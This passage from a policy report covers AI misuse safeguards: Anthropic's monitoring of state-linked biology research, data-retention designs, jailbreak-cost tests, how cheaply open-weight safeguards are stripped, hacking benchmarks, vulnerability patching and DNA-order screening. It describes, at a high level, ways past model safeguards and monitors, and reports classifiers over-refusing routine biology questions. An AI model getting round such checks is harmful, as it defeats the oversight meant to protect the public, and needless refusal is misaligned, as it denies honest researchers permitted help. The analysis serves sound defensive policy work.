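Several experts doubt that the cases reveal much about weapons programmes. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, points out that the pathogens already threaten public health and that the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. Before linking a project to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, and about the country's other activities. Evading Anthropic's blocks might indicate secrecy, or only that a scientist wants the best tools. An anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity likewise told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers seeking help that their American and European colleagues already have.

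These objections are strong reasons not to treat the scientists as weapons developers, but weaker reasons to help with the most dangerous experiments, because an altered virus can escape from a laboratory whatever its maker intended.

Monitoring can also become surveillance of science. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argues that seeing this activity helps defenders, partly because researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets". A foreign scientist could reasonably see this as an American company gathering intelligence on laboratories. Researchers who expect to be watched may keep unpublished ideas away from monitored models, and the company would then no longer see those ideas.

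Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions, because identifying the scientists, who may be innocent, could expose them to harm. But without those details, outsiders can't check the company's judgment. Independent biosecurity experts could review the records in confidence and hear appeals from scientists who lose access. At present the company alone decides what to look for and what to publish. Gounder also quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who credited the company for finding and disclosing the cases. But he noted that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks.

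### Who keeps the conversations?

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored requests to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, and the models' answers for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees normally cannot read them. If software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days, except what the law requires it to keep. The 30-day period is a compromise, since it lets reviewers see only a small part of a project that lasts a year.

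Anthropic's data retention rule changed nothing for ordinary subscribers, whose conversations the company already kept. It affected businesses whose zero-retention agreements it overrode, as Forrester notes. For example, a hospital may have promised patients that no outside company will store their records, and a law firm has to protect privileged documents. Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

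In August OpenAI announced a different approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure, or stored by OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of an alert. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed away from its own data retention requirement two weeks later, after complaints from businesses. The replacement lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to the customers' staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must therefore find people to handle the alerts.

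Both designs suit a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or a criminal using a stolen password. If the customer is the attacker, OpenAI still receives a signal it can act on, but Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, who could ignore them. This is a realistic problem, because the platform in the chikungunya case used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic could reduce the risk by vetting customers before offering them this arrangement and by requiring them to report serious alerts.

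Under either design, software still has to read the conversations, so customers must trust the program even if no employee of the AI company sees the text. The change also left a temporary gap in detection for some customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that effective detection requires stored data, but the company offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready.

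### Outside tests of the safeguards

FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no general method of bypassing either model's safeguards for less than an estimated $14,000. That would deter many individuals, but it is a small sum for a gang that demands more than a million dollars from one victim.

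UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds progress in safeguards. When experts tested two models released six months apart, they needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as the other's for some kinds of request. But AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

Another test shows why several layers of safeguards are better than one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's model before its release in November. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse. Versions with all the safeguards switched on refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the failure in the model's training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without classifiers.

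Ambiguous biology questions remain difficult to screen. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. The test could not separate the effect of classifiers from the effect of other safeguards. But the result is consistent with the venom and toxin cases, and it suggests that stricter filters could burden many honest biologists while still missing the research that most needs attention.

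### How much goes unnoticed?

A company can publish only the misuse it has noticed. Anthropic's 30-day search found 35 of the research projects it was looking for. If it caught 70% of them, there were 50 in total, and if it caught 10%, there were 350. The published number doesn't show which is right, and neither does the fact that Anthropic has disclosed only five biology cases.

Companies could estimate how much misuse they miss by having experts act out realistic misuse on test accounts, without warning the investigators, and publishing the share that the investigators catch. They could also compare two detection methods that use different evidence. Suppose an analysis of conversations finds 40 malicious accounts, an analysis of payments and logins finds 30, and 12 accounts appear on both lists. The second analysis found 12 of the 40 accounts that the first found, or 30%. If it also found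 30% of all malicious accounts, there are about 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different accounts, so both methods missed about 42. The real number missed would probably be higher, because a user who is careful about what they write is likely to be careful about payments and logins too.

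## How much time do restrictions buy before open-weight models catch up?

In hacking, restrictions on the best closed models keep comparable abilities from the public for about four to seven months. After that, anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model of similar skill without identity checks or monitoring.

Both of those defences run on the developer's computers. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own, the developer receives no requests to block, has no records to search and cannot close an account. A downloaded model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo that training at little cost. Most attackers would not have to do this themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for everyone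 else. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, but attackers can rent it. Rental companies could watch for misuse, but attackers can move to one that doesn't.

The capability lag is the time between a closed frontier model showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If attackers cannot get past the closed model's restrictions, the restrictions delay them by that long. A jailbreak or a stolen account shortens the delay.

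### The lag in hacking

The main measurement comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring a decade of security experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks, including The Last Ones. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. The last row of the table comes from a newer AISI test.

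| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

In similar internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The lag has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and each depends on only a few models, so they don't establish a steady trend. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model released seven months earlier, so the July range describes the best open-weight model on each test, not open-weight models in general.

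AISI also warned that its July result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence came later that month, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But in 41 tests of turning a known browser flaw into an attack, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that closed models were clearly better at continuing a long operation after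 setbacks.

On 4 November, Moonshot caught up with June's closed frontier by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is effectively a tie. Each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused no requests. Neither model could take over Zero Energy, a network that OpenAI's two Astra models have solved. AISI concludes that the lag between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held". Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier in 2027.

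Some defenders got a longer head start than others. The roughly 50 organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had about seven months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and the 150 or so that joined in June had about five. A hospital that never joined had to rely on others' repairs.

### Other measures of the lag

The lag is similar on measures of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

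Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different methods. Raschka (2026) measured it from the first public closed model with the same overall score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, he found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better show what it can do on an unfamiliar task.

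None of these figures measures help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other fields. The SecureBio scores that Reflection AI published are the nearest substitute. They show that restricting closed models can no longer keep knowledge of laboratory work with pathogens scarce, but they do not show how long open-weight models took to acquire that knowledge. Delaying access could still matter for more advanced help, such as using design software to alter a pathogen. To measure how long open-weight models take to catch up on such work, researchers would need to give open and closed models the same advanced tasks with safeguards off.

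### Why open-weight developers catch up quickly

Developers who follow the leader have an easier job because they know that an ability is possible, and published papers and models save them many failed experiments. Training also gets cheaper, but not fast enough to explain the lag by itself. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level fell fourfold a year, a $1 billion model would still cost about $560 million five months later. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at six to 18 months, longer than most estimates, and describes it as remarkable that developers with far smaller budgets have kept it so stable.

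Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, is another shortcut. The weaker model's developer collects good answers instead of finding them by trial and error, and needs only ordinary access to the stronger model. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through 16 million exchanges. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reports. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

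Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. Developers use it widely, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic have restrictions on using it to build competing models. Reuters quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

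K3.1 Pro fits the second view somewhat better. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on later training, including practice by trial and error in hundreds of fields. Rivals had little chance to copy hacking answers from Mythos 5, because few people could use it and Fable's classifiers passed such requests to a weaker model. Moonshot may still have distilled other skills, such as programming, that make a model better at hacking. Tighter checks on accounts would therefore probably lengthen the lag but would not stop capable developers from catching up.

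### What the delay is for

Helen Toner values restrictions for the time they give defenders. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a frontier developer showing that a model can do something dangerous and that ability becoming widely available. During this period, society knows roughly what is coming.

Suppose restrictions give defenders a head start, and an organisation uses it to fix known flaws in its software. If it fixes half of the remaining flaws in each fixed period, the share left is:

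**share of flaws remaining = ½ ^ (length of delay ÷ time needed to fix half)**

| Time needed to fix half | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 56% |

The slower organisation is worse off after ten months than the faster one is after four. It would need 16 months to get down to 40%. Fixing flaws four times as fast would therefore help it as much as a delay four times as long, but no delay helps an organisation that doesn't fix any flaws.

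These percentages make the faster organisation look safer than it is, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If that organisation started with 50 flaws, about 20 would remain after four months. Real repair rates vary widely, and new flaws keep appearing. A repair can also show attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the update.

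A five-month delay can help much less in biology than in cybersecurity. It is long enough to install many software updates, but rarely long enough to develop a vaccine, test it and build a stockpile. Governments therefore have to start these preparations well before a model shows dangerous biological abilities.

Defenders also have more time to prepare if developers promptly disclose what their closed models can do. If open-weight models lag by five months and a developer waits three months to disclose a dangerous ability it has discovered, outside defenders have two months left. Each stronger frontier model restarts this process, so defenders need permanent repair teams and budgets rather than a single emergency programme.

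### Removing dangerous material from training

Developers of open-weight models can also try to leave out the dangerous ability before they publish the weights. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro by removing hacking from its training data and practice tasks while keeping general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

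Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for its predecessor, K3. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, so the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

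This was probably a weak test of the method. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so any hacking material in K3's original training data would already have shaped the model. Hacking is also unusually hard to remove, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them.

Biology looks more promising, since a developer can remove much of the text about dangerous pathogens without making the model worse at programming or history. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training small models from scratch on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. These models did as well on unrelated tasks as unfiltered ones, and still resisted acquiring the missing knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject. Safeguards that developers add after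 training usually fail after much less further training.

Filtering also has limits. A larger model may be better at working out what its training left out, and K3.1 Pro has roughly 400 times as many parameters as the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. Tse and colleagues add that filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or search tool supplies. This matters more for agents, which can look things up, than for a chatbot working from memory.

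Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest virologists, and verifying their identity can't restore knowledge the model never learned. They could instead use a closed model through a trusted-access programme, if they qualify. Filtering protects the public only while every developer of a comparable open-weight model does it. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, beating Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

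### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let researchers outside the company that developed a model study how it works, repeat experiments and check the developer's claims. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its own safety research. Other users can adapt a model to needs that large companies neglect. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

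Open-weight models also help defenders. A bank or ministry can search its own code for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company, and no government can switch the model off as the United States did with Fable and Mythos in June. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations secure older software that gets little attention. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long run on a simulated network with Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2. For defenders who cannot get trusted access, an open-weight release may be their first strong tool, so holding it back prolongs their disadvantage against attackers who have stolen access to a closed model.

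Wide access also limits the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. These benefits are strong reasons to keep most models open, but weaker reasons to publish the most capable model immediately, because the Māori broadcaster and the cassava farmers do not need the best hacking model. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights last. A staged release preserves most of the benefits of openness and gives defenders some warning, but the Firefox attacks show that GLM-5.3 was still dangerous when it came out.

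Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little risk because attackers can do almost as much with models that are already public. This is reasonable for a single release, but small increases in risk accumulate. If each of five releases raises attackers' chance of success by 10%, that chance ends up about 61% higher than before the first. A developer should therefore also compare the new model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available two years earlier.

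Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make from the weights, since attackers may soon remove the safeguards from the version the developer publishes. OpenAI ran such a test in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found it weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered to the public. If the same test showed that a model was much more capable than anything already available, the developer would have a good reason to delay publication, because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards.

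## Can software be repaired faster than attackers exploit it?

A company with its own security engineers and automatic updates can probably repair most flaws before attackers use them. The volunteers who maintain much free software are struggling to keep up with the flaws that AI finds, and many hospitals, schools and utilities install repairs late or never.

### The life of a software flaw

A flaw usually passes through six steps before it stops being a danger:

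1. Discovery: someone finds what looks like a weakness in the code.
2. Report: the finder tells the software's maintainers, usually in private.
3. Confirmation: the maintainers reproduce the problem and decide how serious it is.
4. Patch: they change the code to remove the flaw and test the change.
5. Release: they publish a new version, usually with a notice about the flaw.
6. Installation: users replace the old version.

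People who find a software vulnerability normally keep the details secret so that users have time to update. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if one comes sooner.

AI has sped up the discovery of flaws the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20% of the flaws in a test called CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. AI can also write a short program that triggers a flaw, which makes the flaw easier to confirm, and it can draft a patch. It helps much less with installing the patch, because someone still has to decide when a hospital can restart its machines and whether its old equipment will work with the new version.

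When only discovery gets faster, unfinished work piles up at the later steps. Suppose a team can patch five flaws a week. If AI raises the number the team learns about from five to 50 a week, its list of unrepaired flaws grows by 45 every week. Those flaws existed before, but attackers with similar AI can now find them too.

### Do defenders gain more from AI?

A software company can read all of its code, including parts that attackers never see, and can test a new version before releasing it. Once the company fixes a flaw and users install the update, an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another.

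Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, see a precedent in older bug-finding tools. A fuzzer feeds a program random or malformed input until it breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send the program down each path. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although attackers could download them too, they became mainly defensive tools because defenders paid for much of their development and had better access to the systems they tested. Google, for example, runs fuzzers on important open-source software at no charge, and said in 2025 that this had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities.

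Defenders may benefit even more if they and the attackers use similar AI models, because similar models probably find many of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 60 of them. If a defender uses the model first and fixes all 60, an attacker with the same model will find nothing, even though 40 flaws remain.

The precedent is less reassuring for organisations that use software but don't write it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw, and two months later the WannaCry malware spread through computers that still had the flaw. It disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other health services.

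Some organisations cannot install a repair even when they want to. Curl is a free data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's code on a Windows computer and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another program had installed the copy and only that program's maker could safely replace it. The company first had to identify that program.

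### Project Glasswing's results

Besides giving Glasswing's partners early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May 2026 the models had found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and rated 1,094 of those as high or critical.

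Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic counts a flaw as "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, whether or not the flaw is public. He recorded the May totals for reports and patches. Anthropic (2026) last updated the totals on 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
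| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports that had gone through this review and 3,225 that had not. It says it lacks the capacity to report all the flaws it has confirmed.

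In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without a notice, and the maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports no longer explains much, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some were duplicates or mistakes, but many of the rest are probably real flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

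These totals exclude repairs that Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Anthropic says the first partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that outsiders cannot see how many the partners have fixed.

### Schneier's and VulnCheck's criticisms

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches, that the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that it did not change the finding. But outsiders cannot tell from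 a fingerprint whether a finding is important, so they have to wait for the details to judge that.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has followed the project more closely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and counts only 15 new fixes since September. This makes the results look worse than they are. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard counts 629 for which maintainers have released a patch. The dashboard's total was 421 in September, so it had grown by 208, not 15. Most of the 37,966 suspected flaws had also never reached a maintainer who could fix them.

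Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity also sees the roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited, which that definition does not support. The duplicates still burdened maintainers, because Anthropic had reported the same flaw to many of them more than once.

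His doubts about quality are better founded. Anthropic's "true positive" rate of 94.2% covers only the sixth of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts real bugs that maintainers already knew about or do not intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers cannot rely on ratings this inflated to decide what to fix first.

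Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was overstated. But defenders find flaws early to keep attackers from using them, so a successful project would also produce a low number.

In October 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that sign up. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published on 11 November.

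### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the most favourable case because it has paid engineers who know the code and Firefox normally updates itself. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026, 14 of them of high severity. Anthropic says Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3's attacks on newly repaired Firefox flaws show that users are exposed until the update reaches them.

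AI produced more work and smaller gains for curl. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a Mythos report from May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team spent several hours checking them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Mythos had also missed flaws. Other people searched the code, and a release soon afterwards fixed 18 flaws of low or medium severity, including one that was 25 years old (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*).

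In November, OSS Scanner sent the curl project 45 reports at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. If checking and fixing each report takes half a day, 45 reports would take one developer about a month.

Curl's code had already been through years of testing, including scans with other AI tools that led to at least 200 bug fixes, so there were fewer serious flaws left to find. Stenberg calls the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing, but he says AI tools find flaws far better than older code analysers. He expects projects that have never used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws. He said in 2026 that AI reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared. The difficulty now is too many accurate reports of minor problems.

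### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For 23.4% of the exploited flaws, down from 28.9%, attacks began on or before the day of publication, too early for any user to install a patch in time.

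It is less clear that AI has sped up attacks. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months. A median can also fall because attackers switch to different kinds of software. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, or 1.3%, which was no higher than the rate for other flaws. All these figures predate the strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026.

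For the most serious flaws, defenders may have only days. Rapid7, a security company, reports that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. This figure covers only high and critical flaws that made the list, so it is not comparable with VulnCheck's 80 days.

Many organisations take longer than either figure. Poireault's magazine reported in October that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Nobody has to patch everything quickly, though. For every 100 flaws published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded only 1.4 newly exploited ones. A US government directive therefore tells agencies to prioritise patches by risk, with a three-day deadline in the most urgent cases. A small hospital could apply the same priorities, but it may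 have nobody available to patch within three days.

### What would speed up repairs

**Paid maintainers.** Curl received more than one security report a day in May, about twice the rate of 2025. Its maintainers were so exhausted that they accepted no reports in July. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought this might persuade worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. Companies that use free software can leave the cost to others, so governments or groups of large users may have to pay. According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security can go towards patching software and automating that work. But credits buy only AI use. The same sum in cash would pay 175 developers $200,000 each for a year.

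**AI-written patches.** In three weeks, companies using the Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as had been patched by November through Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference mostly to the companies fixing their own code. At curl, a few AI-written patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes required human work, and one proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove. AI patches are therefore most useful where a project has thorough automatic tests and someone who knows the code.

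**Automatic updates** install fixes on phones and browsers soon after release, but they can also spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Makers can reduce this risk by updating a small share of machines first. Updates for hospital scanners and factory controls need more careful testing, and old devices may have no maker left to provide them.

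**Vendor liability.** Customers often bear the losses when a company sells them insecure software. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 it will require them to provide security updates for years after a sale. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, can make manufacturers pay people harmed by a missing security update. It is too early to judge the results of either law. Both largely spare volunteers who give their code away, which is sensible, because fines would drive them out without fixing anything.

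**Help for under-defended institutions.** Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws in such systems. But finding more flaws does little for a school that cannot fix the ones it already knows about. Shared teams that install updates for many small institutions, and money to replace old equipment, would probably help more.

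These teams could also protect systems without a patch, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and disconnecting old machines from the internet. Developers can help by removing or shutting off code that attackers could reach but few users need. Claude flagged 493 such opportunities in 25 open-source projects, according to *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026). To find out which kinds of help work, governments could compare how quickly assisted and unassisted hospitals install urgent patches, and how often attackers break into each group.

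## What can stop a biological attack that AI has helped to plan?

No defence outside the AI model would stop every attacker. Checks on DNA orders are the best way to block a lone person who has to buy materials, but these checks are still mostly voluntary for suppliers. A state can make its own DNA, so other governments have to deter it. If an attack goes ahead, early detection, masks, clean air and medicines can limit the harm.

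### How suppliers check DNA orders

Biologists routinely buy made-to-order DNA online. In 2017 two Canadian scientists used it to recreate horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. They were working on vaccines and cancer treatments, but their success showed that locking up the last samples of a virus does not stop people from making it.

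Gene-synthesis screening combines two checks. In the sequence check, software compares the order with the DNA of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist reviews any match. In the customer check, the supplier confirms the buyer's identity and checks that they have a plausible reason for the order. The supplier needs both checks because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same sequence, and a buyer with a respectable employer may still intend harm.

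Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for screening orders, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Most suppliers belong to it, but membership is voluntary. Stewart writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that the screening software raises many false alarms, which people must review at some expense. A supplier that skips screening can therefore charge less.

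In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them without being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

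A supplier may also miss the danger if the buyer divides an order among several companies. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes a central system that would look for divided orders across suppliers. Companies would have to trust it with their customers' unpublished designs, which are often trade secrets.

A newly designed organism would not be on any list of known dangers. CSIS counts 63 pathogens and toxins on the main US list, and about 150 in total when those under export control are included. Some newer screening programs try to predict what a sequence does instead of only checking what it resembles, but that is much harder.

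### Microsoft's test of screening software

A team led by Microsoft tested this weakness in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers used AI protein-design software to create digital designs for about 76,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, including toxins, and ran them through four screening programs.

The programs recognised the natural proteins well but missed many of the altered ones. The EA Crux Project's wiki page *Bioweapons* reports that they missed over 75%, but the programs' results varied too much for one figure to describe them all. After a software update, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work.

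Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many of the escaping versions would have been toxic. It also covered only single proteins. A virus needs many parts that work together, so disguising a whole virus without disabling it is probably much harder, which makes the result a stronger warning about toxins than about epidemics. The remaining 3% still matters, although an attacker would not know which versions both escaped and worked, and would also have to pass the customer check.

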